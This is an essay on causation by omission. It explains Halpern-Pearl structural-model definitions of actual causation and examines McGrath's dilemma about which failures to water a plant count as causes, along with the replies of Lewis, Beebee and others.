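# Causation by Omission in Structural Models

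## Omissions, counterfactuals and structural models

Causation by omission occurs when something's failure to happen causes an outcome. Suppose a friend promises to water a plant while its owner is away but never does, and the plant dies. Most people will say that the friend's failure caused the death. This is slightly odd, because the friend did nothing to the plant and may have been in another city all week. A natural reply is that the plant would have lived if the friend had watered it. Much of the theory of causation by omission starts from this idea, and structural models, which are sets of variables joined by equations, are now the most popular tool for making it exact.

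McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, discusses nearly the same case, in which Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, but uses "omission" much more broadly than everyday speech, where the word suggests a lapse. In this sense, an omission occurs if no event of a certain type, such as Barry watering the plant, occurs during the period in question. The definition doesn't require a promise or duty, so a stranger who has never heard of the plant also omits to water it. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, uses the term just as broadly and counts even the failure of rain to fall.

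The claim about the friend concerns one plant and one week. Philosophers call it a claim of actual causation, as distinct from general causal claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer" or "neglect kills plants". Hitchcock (2021) points out in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that claims of actual causation depend on what actually happened, and that people typically make them afterwards, often when considering blame or liability.

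David Hume gave the counterfactual idea its classic wording in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis built a full theory on it in 1973, and lawyers call it the but-for test. An outcome counterfactually depends on a candidate cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Lewis at first applied this only to events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), cases such as a gardener's failure to water the plants later convinced him to include absences. To test an omission, we suppose that an event of the missing type did occur and ask whether the outcome would still have followed, for example whether the plant would still have died if the friend had watered it.

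But we also have to decide what else changes when we imagine the friend watering the plant. Perhaps the friend would have watered it only if a trip had fallen through, and without the trip many other things would have gone differently. Lewis's rule was to keep the past as it was until just before the imagined change and let events unfold from there. He excluded "backtracking" counterfactuals, which revise the past to make room for the change. Structural models follow a very similar rule, in a form that reduces to arithmetic.

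### Building the model

Structural equations go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and economists adopted them soon after. The version relevant here comes from *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008; journal version 2005).

A model starts with variables, and each variable has a range, the set of values it can take. For the plant, two variables will do most of the work:

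- W = 1 if the friend waters the plant during the week, and W = 0 if not;
- D = 1 if the plant dies, and D = 0 if it survives.

Both variables take values in {0, 1}, though a variable could have a larger range, such as one for the number of litres. The friend's omission is W = 0, which has the same standing in the model as the action W = 1 and requires no strange negative event. That is a large part of the appeal of these models for anyone who thinks omissions can be causes.

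W and D are endogenous variables: the model's equations determine their values. Something must get the equations started, and that is the job of the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. One is enough here. Let U = 1 if the friend's memory, mood and travel plans are such as to lead to a watering, and U = 0 if they are not. The equations are then

W = U

D = 1 − W.

A context is a choice of values for the exogenous variables. In the story's context, U = 0, so W = 0 and D = 1, which means the friend doesn't water the plant and it dies. Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict themselves to models without feedback, in which no variable influences itself through other variables. Such a model has exactly one solution in each context, and you can find it by solving the equations in order.

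The equals sign in these equations works like an assignment in a programming language. D = 1 − W means that the value of W determines the value of D, not the reverse. In algebra, one could rearrange it as W = 1 − D, but in a structural model that would mean, falsely, that the plant's fate determines whether the friend waters it. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, treats each equation as shorthand for a set of non-backtracking counterfactuals, one for every combination of values on the right-hand side. D = 1 − W stands for two of them: if the friend were to water the plant, it would survive, and if the friend were not to water it, it would die.

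The equation D = 1 − W does not hold in all conditions, since a plant can survive without a friend's help when it rains. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, deal with this by building the background conditions into the equation. It then means that, given the actual weather and no other source of water, the plant's survival depended on the friend. In their example, a neighbour fails to water a homeowner's flowers during a hot, dry spell, and they observe that the flowers' death depends on the weather just as much as on the neighbour. The weather is not a cause in the model above because the model has no variable for it.

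This follows from Halpern and Pearl's general rule that only endogenous variables can be causes or effects. In their example, if a model of burning wood leaves oxygen out or treats it as exogenous, the presence of oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire. Someone studying fires on Mount Everest would probably want an oxygen variable, and then the presence of oxygen might well be a cause. So a failure to act can be a cause in a model only if the model has an endogenous variable for the omitted action.

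The last piece is the intervention. To find out what would have happened if the friend had watered the plant, strike out the equation W = U, write W = 1 in its place, and leave the equation for D alone. The result is D = 0. In the usual notation,

(M, u) ⊨ [W ← 1](D = 0),

which reads: in model M and context u, if W were set to 1, D would be 0. Note that U stays at 0 throughout. The friend is still just as forgetful, and the watering happens anyway, so nothing backtracks. The word "intervention" suggests an experimenter, but Halpern and Hitchcock stress that no human agency need be involved. It is enough that some independent process overrides the usual causes of W. Lewis spoke of a "small miracle", which comes to much the same thing.

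The plant dies in the actual context but lives under the intervention. So D = 1 counterfactually depends on W = 0, which matches the ordinary verdict about the friend.

### Why dependence is not enough

A definition of actual causation based on dependence alone handles this case, but not every case. The standard counterexample is a forest fire. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes it with three variables, each with the values 0 and 1: L for lightning, MD for a match that an arsonist drops, and FF for the forest fire. Lightning strikes, the arsonist drops the match, and the forest burns down.

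If the fire needed both the lightning and the match, the equation is FF = min(L, MD), and each factor passes the but-for test because there would be no fire without it. If either would have sufficed, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). The forest then still burns when only L or only MD is set to 0, because the other factor is enough. The fire depends on neither factor, so under a pure but-for test neither is by itself a cause, which is implausible.

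Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to test for dependence under a contingency, a setting of other variables that is held fixed while the candidate cause changes. With MD held at 0, the forest burns if lightning strikes and doesn't burn otherwise. The match masks this dependence when MD is 1, because it would start the fire even without lightning.

Without restrictions, this idea would count far too many things as causes, because we could make almost anything depend on anything else by changing enough of the surroundings. Most of the definition therefore consists of restrictions.

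### The Halpern-Pearl definition

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) calls the Halpern-Pearl (HP) definition of actual causality perhaps the most prominent one now in use. Halpern co-developed that definition, so he is not a neutral judge, but *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) also calls the HP proposals the most influential account, while noting that the cycle of counterexamples and new proposals continues.

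Let X be the candidate cause (one or more variables) with actual value x, and let φ be the outcome. In the 2005 form, X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold.

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The cause and the outcome both actually occur.
- **AC2.** The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and H, and there are values x′ for X and h′ for H such that:
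  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, H ← h′] ¬φ. With the variables in H at the values h′, changing X from x to x′ makes the outcome fail to occur.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, H′ ← h′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset H′ of H and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values. If X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs, even when only some of the variables in H take their new values and any of those in Z return to their actual ones.
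- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Halpern and Pearl call this version of the definition preliminary and refine it slightly later in the same paper. AC1 is obvious, and AC3 only removes irrelevant parts from causes. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2 is the main condition. Its clause (a) applies the but-for test under a contingency, and clause (b) excludes contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. An example from Ned Hall shows why clause (b) is needed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Almost everyone says that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. Yet clause (a) alone would count Billy's throw as a cause, because whether the bottle shatters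 depends on his throw under the contingency that Suzy doesn't throw.

To separate the two throws, the model needs variables for whose rock hits the bottle. We can then test Billy's throw under the contingency in which Suzy doesn't throw, with "Billy's rock hits the bottle" reset to its actual value, 0. Even if Billy throws, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole, so clause (b) fails and his throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw counts as a cause under the contingency in which Billy doesn't throw.

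The 2005 wording of clause (b) added the requirement about every subset of H. In a case due to Mark Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own gun, killing a prisoner. The original 2001 definition made A's loading a cause of the death, because of a contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't. But if we change only what C does, so that neither B nor C shoots, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. A's loading is therefore not a cause under the 2005 wording.

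### The 2015 modification

More counterexamples followed. Some authors responded by adding a ranking of possibilities by how normal they are. Halpern's 2015 paper changes AC2 itself, and makes it a good deal simpler. Other variables may no longer take hypothetical values during the test. They may only stay frozen at the values they actually had:

- **AC2, modified.** There is a set H of endogenous variables, with actual values h, and a value x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, H ← h] ¬φ.

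Clause (b) is no longer needed, because holding variables fixed at their actual values can't change what actually happened. Halpern and Pass describe a cause as a but-for cause conditional on some fact that actually holds. In the bottle case, that fact is that Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold it fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. Holding true facts fixed never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw in this way. Halpern calls the combination of the fixed variables, their values and the changed value of X a witness, because it demonstrates the dependence.

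The 2015 definition changes the verdict on the forest fire. When either source would have sufficed, the fire depends on the lightning only if MD is set to 0, which the 2015 definition doesn't allow because the match was in fact dropped. The lightning alone is therefore not a cause. The cause is the conjunction of L = 1 and MD = 1, and each conjunct is part of a cause. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts. He also concedes that each verdict has some merit, since the 2005 definition fits the thought that lightning caused the fire, while the 2015 definition distinguishes a fire that needed both sources from one that needed only one.

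The dispute over which contingencies to permit does not affect the case of the friend and the plant. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions (2001, 2005 and 2015), with the set H empty. Here the witness is the possibility in which the friend waters the plant. No contingency is needed in any case where an outcome simply depends on an omission.

Sometimes, however, an omission counts as a cause only under a contingency. McGrath imagines that Bertha, who hates the plant, would have doused it with acid if Barry had watered it. Barry doesn't water it, Bertha doesn't use the acid, and the plant dries up. It would have died either way, so its death doesn't depend on Barry's omission, but the omission still looks like the cause. Let A = 1 if Bertha uses the acid. The equations are A = W and D = max(1 − W, A). Setting W to 1 also sets A to 1, so D stays at 1. If A is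 held at its actual value of 0, setting W to 1 gives D = 0. Barry's omission is therefore a cause under both the 2005 and the 2015 forms, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is. McGrath is wary of the example because death by acid may not be the same event as death by drought. In a model, this depends on the values D can take. If D records only whether the plant is dead, the two deaths count as one outcome. If D has a separate value for each, the death by drought depends on the omission even when A is not held fixed.

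The pattern of the forest fire can also arise with omissions. Suppose the plant needs two waterings, one from each of two friends, and gets neither. The equation is D = 1 − min(W₁, W₂), so a single watering would not have saved it. By the 2005 definition, each friend's omission is a cause of the death, under the contingency that the other friend did water. By the 2015 definition, the two omissions together are the cause, and each is a part of it. Neither answer clearly fits common sense better. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

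### The charge of circularity

A definition of causation that starts from the equation D = 1 − W may seem circular, because the equation already encodes the causal information that watering keeps the plant alive.

Halpern and Pearl reply that they never meant to reduce causation to something non-causal. They take general causal knowledge for granted, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and use it to answer questions about particular cases, such as whether arson caused the fire of 10 June 2000. Halpern and Hitchcock make the same point in terms of interventions. The equations encode what would happen if a variable were set to a new value, but do not directly represent which particular event or omission caused which outcome.

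This reply seems right, and the examples support it. The equation D = 1 − W also holds in a week when the friend remembers to come, but that week there is no omission and no death, so there is no causation by omission. The forest fire is even better evidence. The 2005 and 2015 definitions can be applied to the same equations and the same context and still give different answers about whether the lightning is a cause or only part of one, which could not happen if the equations alone determined the verdict.

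A further question is whether the general knowledge can itself be explained without causal notions. Lewis thought that the truth of counterfactuals rests on non-causal facts. Hitchcock argued in 2001 that, if Lewis was right, the correctness of a set of structural equations rests on non-causal facts too. In that case, he argued, freezing variables adds no circularity, because the pattern of dependence already determines which ones to freeze. Pearl prefers to treat the equations as descriptions of basic mechanisms, without explaining them further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry identifies a remaining difficulty for those who side with Lewis. They must explain what makes a model good enough to trust, and one popular requirement, that it contain enough variables to capture the "essential structure" of the situation, seems to mean its essential causal structure. This is no objection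 for anyone content to explain one causal notion by another.

The choice of model remains an open issue for everybody, however. Halpern and Pearl accept that their verdicts are relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one thing caused another. They count this as a merit because arguments about causes, in court and elsewhere, are often about how best to represent the case. Halpern and Hitchcock add that, given a suitable set of variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations hold among them. The choice of variables is less constrained. The model of the plant has a variable for the friend and none for anybody else, and nothing in the HP definition explains why.

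## McGrath's dilemma: one omission or far too many

That model leaves out other people who could have saved the plant. In McGrath's version of the story, Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice or her plant, doesn't water it either, and neither do Dirk, Eric and everybody else. The plant would have lived if Barry or Carlos had watered it. Yet Alice will say that Barry's omission caused the death and Carlos's didn't, and it is surprisingly hard to explain why she is right.

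The argument comes down to five claims that cannot all be true:

1. Barry's not watering the plant was a cause of its death.
2. Carlos's not watering the plant was not a cause of its death.
3. If Barry's omission was a cause and Carlos's was not, then some difference between their cases matters to causation.
4. The only differences on offer are that Barry made a promise and that he was the obvious person to do the watering.
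5. Promises and obviousness have no bearing on what causes what.

Someone who accepts 3, 4 and 5 has to give up either 1 or 2. Barry's case is about as good an example of causation by omission as any, so if his omission wasn't a cause, probably no omission is. And if Carlos's omission was a cause, so were Dirk's and yours. McGrath concludes that omissions cause either nothing or vastly more than people ordinarily suppose. She calls this a dilemma because she thinks neither option is acceptable.

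Distance doesn't explain why people don't count Carlos's omission as a cause, even though he could hardly have come from Australia to do the watering. *Causing and Nothingness* (Beebee 2004) raises the same problem with Brown, who lives across the city from Smith's neglected office plants and has no connection with Smith. Brown could have got there easily enough, but people still don't think that Brown's omission killed the plants.

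The argument also doesn't depend on any particular theory of causation. A theory only determines which claim to give up. If counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, then Carlos's omission was a cause. If only events can be causes, or if a cause has to pass energy to its effect, then Barry's omission wasn't a cause. Either way, the theorist has to explain why ordinary people are so wrong.

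### Accepting the extra causes

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) gives up claim 2 with little regret. On his view, the absence of nerve gas in the air around you is keeping you alive. If there is causation by omission, he writes, there is "far more of it than we would normally want to mention".

Lewis thinks both sides have something to explain. People who deny that omissions are causes must explain why we sometimes say they are, and people who accept them must explain why we sometimes refuse to say so, even when the outcome plainly depends on the omission. Lewis, who accepts them, thinks his side has the much easier job, because there are so many reasons not to say something true. It may be irrelevant, or everybody may already know it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett similarly held that a cause is generally worth asserting only if it stands out as significant or surprising. On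 this view, "Carlos's not watering the plant caused its death" is true, but hardly anyone would have a reason to say it. Philosophers call such an explanation pragmatic, because it uses facts about conversation to explain why we don't say the sentence, without denying that the sentence is true.

Lewis offers as a comparison the claim that his birth is a cause of his death, which he thinks is true but too obvious to mention. The 2004 version of *Causation as Influence* adds a story for readers who still doubt this. The gods learn that your death will be a catastrophe for Apollo, so Apollo orders an underling to prevent your birth. The underling fails, you are born, you die, and Apollo complains that your birth caused your death, which seems fair. If your birth would not cause your death in a world without the gods where everything on earth was the same, then idle differences in heaven could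 change what causes what on earth. Lewis finds that hard to believe.

McGrath replies that Lewis and Bennett have misdescribed what needs explaining. They explain why people don't mention Carlos's omission, but people also deny that it was a cause. If Alice is asked whether Carlos's not watering her plant caused its death, she will say that it did not. The model for pragmatic explanations is an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. Someone standing in front of a red British pillar-box in good light would not normally say "That looks red to me", because the remark, though true, suggests some doubt about the colour. Grice had to explain only why people don't say this, because they don't deny that the pillar-box looks red.

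McGrath allows that people sometimes have good conversational reasons to say something false. A professor looking for dinner with a group of hungry philosophers might say that there are no Indian restaurants nearby when there is one that bans philosophers. But she sees no such reason for denying that Carlos's omission was a cause. Alice also believes her denial, which is harder still to explain by the rules of conversation. Those rules might explain why someone says "I don't like you, I love you!" but not why he is confused about whether he likes her.

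A defender of Lewis could answer that people are confused about causation in general. Many would deny, for example, that Caesar's birth caused his death. McGrath thinks this example works against Lewis, because people who deny it tend to change their minds once someone traces the chain of causes from birth to death. The corresponding step with Carlos is to point out that the plant would have lived if he had watered it, but Alice can agree to that and still deny that his omission was a cause. If anything, she will conclude that dependence isn't enough for causation.

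This seems to defeat the simple pragmatic defence, and Montminy and Russo (2015) explain more exactly why in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*. If every student passed a test, "Some students passed" may sound false because it suggests that some failed, but it would clearly be wrong to deny it and say that no student passed. So a misleading suggestion can make a true sentence sound false, but it doesn't make the denial sound true. In Carlos's case, the denial does sound true.

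Montminy and Russo also describe a mechanism that could be used to defend Lewis's view. Suppose Roger has scraped his knee, and someone says "Roger is not going to die". This is literally false, since Roger is mortal, but it sounds true because everyone understands it to mean that he won't die of the scraped knee. For the same reason, "Roger is going to die" sounds false. Perhaps we hear "Carlos's omission didn't cause the death" in the same way, as a remark about the causes that matter for blame. Montminy and Russo don't use the mechanism to defend Lewis, however. They want to respect the intuition that the Queen of England's not watering someone's flowers is not a cause of their wilting, and they use McGrath's own account of what is normal to do so.

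The comparison with Roger also suggests a test. People will readily take back "Roger is not going to die" when reminded that everyone dies eventually. If the case of Carlos is similar, people should admit when pressed that, strictly speaking, his omission was a cause. Beebee expects that some would, because they would notice how similar the cases are, but she doubts that they would accept everything else that follows. In one of her examples, a neighbour's orchids die of thirst, but they would have survived if a cow had somehow got into the house and flicked a glass of water onto them with its tail. Few people would happily agree that the lack of a cow caused the orchids' death. Beebee admits that this is a guess about what people would say, though she knows of no evidence against it.

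### Denying that omissions cause anything

Beebee gives up claim 1. She holds that causation is a relation between events and that an omission is not an event, so no omission causes anything.

Beebee concedes that her view is unpopular, but she thinks Lewis's departs just as far from common sense. Most people would say that Jones's failure to close the fire doors caused a fire, and that the failure of Brown, who was on the other side of the city, did not. Beebee denies that either failure was a cause and Lewis accepts that both were, so each view conflicts with one of these judgments. Nobody can therefore reject Beebee's view merely because it conflicts with ordinary judgments. Lewis saw that they faced the same choice, and remarked in a note that Beebee states "just this dilemma" but chooses the wrong horn.

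She still has to explain why people say that omissions are causes. She says they confuse causing something with explaining it. She borrows David Lewis's own account of explanation, on which explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, which one can do without naming a cause. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is a true explanation, although there is no event of somebody-or-other's shooting him over and above the shot that one particular person fired.

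Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. She stops, and they die. "The orchids died because Flora didn't water them" conveys that Flora didn't water them and that, if she had, their roots would have taken up the water and they would have stayed alive. Both claims are true and informative, and neither requires that Flora's omission caused anything. People then move from "because" to "caused", which is usually harmless, since most explanations do cite a cause.

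McGrath objects that Carlos's omission explains the death of Alice's plant in exactly the same way as Barry's. In each case, the plant missed a watering that would have kept it alive. So if people call an omission a cause whenever it explains something, they ought to call Carlos's a cause as well, and they don't. She adds that Barry is responsible for the death and Carlos isn't, and that this difference seems connected to what each of them caused. If neither omission was a cause, that connection disappears. This second point is weaker. Barry broke a promise, and the plant would have lived if he had kept it, which may be reason enough to blame him whether or not we call his omission a cause.

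McGrath was replying to a 1999 manuscript, and Beebee's 2004 chapter contains an answer. Beebee accepts that "the orchids died because you didn't water them" is as true as "the orchids died because Flora didn't water them." But a true explanation can still be a bad one. If somebody wants to know whom to blame for the orchids, mentioning you is useless and quite misleading. It is also true that Beebee attended a seminar because no hungry polar bear attacked her, though it is hard to imagine that explanation satisfying anyone. She thinks people mistake these unhelpful explanations for false ones.

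Varzi (2007), in *Omissions and Causal Explanations*, defends the same position with the case of little Johnny, who doesn't turn off the gas, and there is an explosion. Varzi grants McGrath's point that rules of conversation can explain why we leave truths unsaid but not why we assert falsehoods. He argues instead that people are talking loosely when they say that Johnny's failure caused the explosion, just as they are when they say that a slice of cheese has holes in it without meaning to take a stand on whether holes exist. If pressed, they could say instead that the cheese is perforated, and that there was an explosion because Johnny didn't turn off the gas.

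That is a reasonable account of what people say about Johnny, but it does less well with people like Carlos. Alice would sincerely deny that "the plant died because Carlos didn't water it", not merely find the sentence unhelpful, just as she would if it contained the word "caused". So McGrath's complaint against Lewis also applies to Beebee and Varzi, though it now concerns "because" rather than "caused". Beebee more or less admits this when she says that a believer in causation by omission can tell the same story, and claims only that her own version is no less plausible. So ordinary judgments don't give either side much support, and both sides need people to be wrong about Carlos in some way.

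### Looking for the rule

McGrath gives up claim 5. She supposes that people are right about both Barry and Carlos and tries to find the rule behind their judgments. She can use the idea of prevention because she isn't trying to explain causation without causal notions. A would-be preventer of the plant's death is a type of event that would have prevented the death if an event of that type had occurred. Watering by Barry and watering by Carlos are both would-be preventers. The rule has to pick out the would-be preventers whose omission counts as a cause.

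Counterfactual dependence can't do this, because the death depends on all these omissions. McGrath considers only cases with such dependence, which lets her set aside complications like Bertha's acid, and looks for something to add to dependence.

Her first idea is that Barry was the person most likely to save the plant. Philosophers often put such ideas in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The closest worlds are those most like ours. On this proposal, an omission is a cause if, in the closest world where anything prevents the death, an event of the omitted type does so. Presumably Barry, not Carlos, waters the plant in that world. If Barry and Amanda both promise and Barry is slightly more likely to turn up, only Barry's omission counts, which is a small problem. McGrath thinks one could fix this by counting several worlds as equally close.

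Larry is a bigger problem for the proposal. He is a habitual liar who promises to water people's plants because he wants to see them die. If he promises Alice this and then does nothing, his omission is surely a cause of her plant's death. But he was never going to water it. The closest possible rescue is by Alice's neighbour Andrew, who nearly walked past her window and, if he had, would have noticed the drooping plant and broken in to save it. The proposal therefore implies that Larry's omission is not a cause.

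The proposal also counts some omissions as causes when they are not. Suppose Alice meant to ask Andrew to look after the plant, forgot to call, and went on holiday. Andrew is completely reliable, so in the closest world where the plant survives, she calls and he waters it. The proposal therefore makes Andrew's omission a cause of the death, although nobody asked him to do anything. Alice's failure to arrange for the plant's care caused the death.

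Beebee considers a more relaxed version, on which the omitted event only has to occur in some reasonably close world, and rejects it for much the same reason. If a dog owner ignores his dog's eye infection and the dog goes blind, his neglect caused the blindness, even if he is so negligent that he would never have gone to the vet. Otherwise anyone could avoid causing harm by being negligent enough. Beebee also sees no non-arbitrary way to decide how close the world must be. Bernstein nevertheless defends a view of this type, on which omissions count as causes when the omitted events are closer to actuality. Larry seems to be a problem for that view too, since any world where he keeps his promise is distant.

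Bernstein's survey describes another attempt to manage without norms, by the philosopher Phil Dowe, who looks for the omission at the right level of detail. It is too specific to say that the gardener didn't water the plant while humming, because the humming makes no difference. Even saying that the gardener didn't water it is too specific, because rain would have done just as well. For Dowe, the cause is that the plant got no water from any source. Bernstein objects that this solves a different problem. We wanted to know how the gardener's omission differs from the Queen's, which is just as specific, and Dowe's answer counts neither as a cause.

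The difference between Larry and Andrew seems to be that Larry ought to have watered the plant and Andrew had no duty to. So McGrath next tries adding the condition that an omission is a cause only if the person concerned morally ought to have prevented the outcome. This is much too narrow. Kathy is late because her alarm clock doesn't ring, but alarm clocks have no moral duties. The condition also fails for some human omissions. If a hit man doesn't shoot Mr. Big, and Mr. Big boards his plane, the hit man's not shooting was a cause of the boarding, even though he had no moral duty to shoot him. A football example of Beebee's makes the same point. The ball comes into the penalty area, neither England's attacker Owen nor their goalkeeper Seaman gets to it, and England lose. Either could have scored, but only Owen's failure counts as a cause of the defeat, because scoring from crosses is the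 attacker's job.

Surprise also fails to identify which omissions are causes, although we do expect people to keep promises and alarm clocks to ring. Actual expectations won't do, since a lack of rain could kill plants in a world with no one to expect rain, so McGrath considers what it would be reasonable to expect. Cases involving Larry show that this fails too. Suppose he fabricates plenty of evidence that Iris, who is innocent, will water the plant. It is then reasonable to expect her to water it, but her omission isn't a cause. And if there is plenty of evidence of Larry's lying, it isn't reasonable to expect him to water the plant, but his omission is still a cause. The problem, according to McGrath, is that reasonable expectations change with the evidence, while the facts about what caused the plant's death do not.

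Evidence does sometimes seem to matter, though. Beebee reports an argument by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton about a drug with harmful side effects. The manufacturer's failure to warn patients was a cause of the harm if the manufacturer knew of the risk or should have known, but it would be silly to call it a cause if nobody could have foreseen the side effects. This need not count against McGrath, because the evidence may matter only because the manufacturer's duty is to warn people about dangers it can foresee.

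### What is supposed to happen

McGrath appeals to what is normal because it is broader than moral duty and doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. Something is normal, in her sense, if it is supposed to happen. People are supposed to keep their promises, alarm clocks to ring at the set time, hearts to pump blood, rain to come in April, and water to flow downhill.

These are different kinds of "supposed to". On McGrath's account, each comes from a standard, and the standards vary from case to case, as they do for correctness. Moving a rook diagonally is incorrect by the rules of chess, and beating eggs with a spoon is incorrect by the standards of cookery. People invented both standards, but they didn't invent the one by which a false belief is incorrect. Likewise, people decide what alarm clocks are supposed to do, but not what hearts are supposed to do.

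Something is normal if it is supposed to happen, even if it usually doesn't. Tadpoles are supposed to grow into frogs, although most of them get eaten first, and an unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring on time. But a regularity can create a standard. Because Kathy always has quarters in her pocket for the payphone, a day when she has none is abnormal. Standards can also conflict. The lobsters in the tank at Frank's Fish belong at the bottom of the ocean by the standards of biology, but in the tank by the standards of Frank's Fish.

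With this in hand, McGrath defines a normal would-be preventer. Imagine that something had prevented the outcome, and consider the closest worlds where this happens. If it is normal there, by some standard that is actually in force, for an event of a given type to do the preventing, then that type of event is a normal would-be preventer. The first version of her proposal is:

*An omission causes an outcome if and only if both occur and the omitted type of event is a normal would-be preventer of the outcome.*

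Barry's promise makes his watering a normal way for the plant to survive. Nothing does the same for Carlos.

McGrath's definition requires the way of preventing the outcome to be normal. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, points out that many readers, including Halpern and Hitchcock, instead take her to mean that only abnormal omissions are causes. Vaassen, who quotes the definition from the 2005 article that grew out of McGrath's chapter, shows that one condition can hold without the other and offers counterexamples to both.

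Violating one standard is enough to make an omission a cause, even if the omission conforms to others. McGrath needs this rule to handle the case of Larry, a habitual liar who promises to water a plant and doesn't. Given his record, not watering it is normal for him. But by the standard of promising, he was supposed to save the plant by watering it, so his omission was a cause. The rule also applies when someone asks Larry's age on his birthday and he answers truthfully. People are supposed to answer truthfully, but doing so breaks with Larry's habits, and that is enough to make his not lying a cause of Harry's putting a forty-first candle on the cake.

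The rule also gives the right answers about the forgetful Alice. Owners are supposed to see that their houseplants get watered, just as they are supposed to see that their carpets get vacuumed. This isn't a moral standard, since there is nothing immoral about letting a carpet get dirty. It makes Alice's failure to arrange for watering a cause, but it doesn't apply to Andrew, whom she never called. In McGrath's last example, an environmentalist named Alan takes a liking to a forest plant that belongs to nobody. He hikes out every week to water it, until one dry week he forgets and it dies. His habit alone sets the standard, so his omission is a cause.

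McGrath's account gives a clearer answer to one of Beebee's cases than Beebee thought possible. Suppose Flora always does favours for her neighbours for about a month and then stops, and on day thirty-one she doesn't water the orchids. Beebee sees no principled way to decide whether this omission is normal or abnormal, and concludes that if causation depended on abnormality, there would be no fact about whether the omission was a cause. McGrath doesn't have to decide, because thirty days of watering create a standard just as Alan's weekly hikes do, and it doesn't matter that Flora's habit of stopping creates another.

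But a rule that accepts any standard may count too many omissions as causes. In McGrath's oddest example, little Theodora believes that Big Bird has not wandered into her yard. Intuitively, Big Bird's not wandering in caused this belief, yet no one would say that he was supposed to appear. McGrath finds the standard in the nature of belief. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so if Big Bird had turned up, it would have been normal for that to prevent Theodora from believing that he hadn't. McGrath gives the same verdict even if Theodora got her belief from a fake newspaper. If standards are this easy to find, Carlos's omission may count as a cause too. Some moralists hold that we all ought to prevent any harm that we can prevent with little sacrifice, and by that standard everyone on Alice's street was supposed to look in on the plant. McGrath requires that the actual situation set the standard,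 but she offers no test for when it does. She describes her account as an outline, and the missing test is a large gap in it.

The bug forced her to change the proposal itself. Suppose that a bug feeds on Alice's plant and dies when the plant dies. Barry's omission caused the bug's death too. But Barry promised to look after a plant, and no standard seems to say that he was supposed to save a bug. McGrath therefore adds a second way for an omission to be a cause:

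*An omission also causes an outcome if the omitted type of event is a normal would-be preventer of some other event, and that event causes the outcome.*

Barry's watering the plant is a normal would-be preventer of its death, and the plant's death causes the bug's death, so Barry's omission causes the bug's death.

This relies on causation passing along a chain, which philosophers dispute. In a well-known example that Lewis discusses, a dog bites off a bomber's right forefinger, so he sets off the bomb with his left hand. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and his using it caused the explosion. Lewis says the bite caused the explosion, but many others disagree. The dispute shouldn't matter much for McGrath's argument, because the bomb would have gone off without the bite, whereas she considers only outcomes that depend on the omission, as the bug's death does.

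### Should causation be partly normative?

If McGrath is right, what caused a plant's death can depend on who promised what. Most philosophers who write about causation would find this very hard to accept, because they regard causation as a paradigm natural relation, like gravity. Beebee says that nobody in her tradition thinks causal facts depend on human norms.

McGrath answers the worry that causation isn't normative by separating two things it could mean. It could mean that there would be causes and effects in a world without people. She agrees, and her account allows this because the standards for hearts and April rain don't depend on human purposes. It could also mean that nothing in nature is normative, which she denies. She says that Newton discovered what force two bodies normally exert on each other, and that Darwin discovered that a peacock's tail normally attracts mates, so the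 natural and the normative may be closer than people thought.

The first part of this reply is fine, but the second is doubtful. A promise stays in force when somebody breaks it, and a heart that stops pumping is still supposed to pump. If two bodies failed to attract each other as Newton's law requires, physicists would look for another force or give up the law, rather than say that the bodies had misbehaved. So the "supposed to" of physics seems to be different from the "supposed to" of promises, and finding the first in nature does little to show that the second belongs there. McGrath anticipates the complaint that her notion is too varied and vague for a theory of causation, and claims only to have made some progress in showing that it is unified.

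Another worry is that McGrath's account lets distant facts affect whether an omission is a cause. Suppose two houses have identical plants, identical dry soil and identical neighbours who stay away, but one neighbour made a promise years ago, in another country, that everyone has since forgotten. That neighbour's omission might then be a cause and the other's not, although everything in and around the two houses is the same. McGrath accepts this in a footnote, and suggests that people who find it absurd are probably thinking of commissions. Lewis's story about Apollo makes the opposite view attractive. If quarrels in heaven can't affect whether a birth causes a death, it is hard to see how a forgotten promise can affect whether an omission does. But claims 1 and 2 are almost enough to lead to McGrath's result. Neither Barry nor Carlos did anything to the plant, so anyone who wants to count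 one omission as a cause and exclude the other will have to appeal to something that happened elsewhere.

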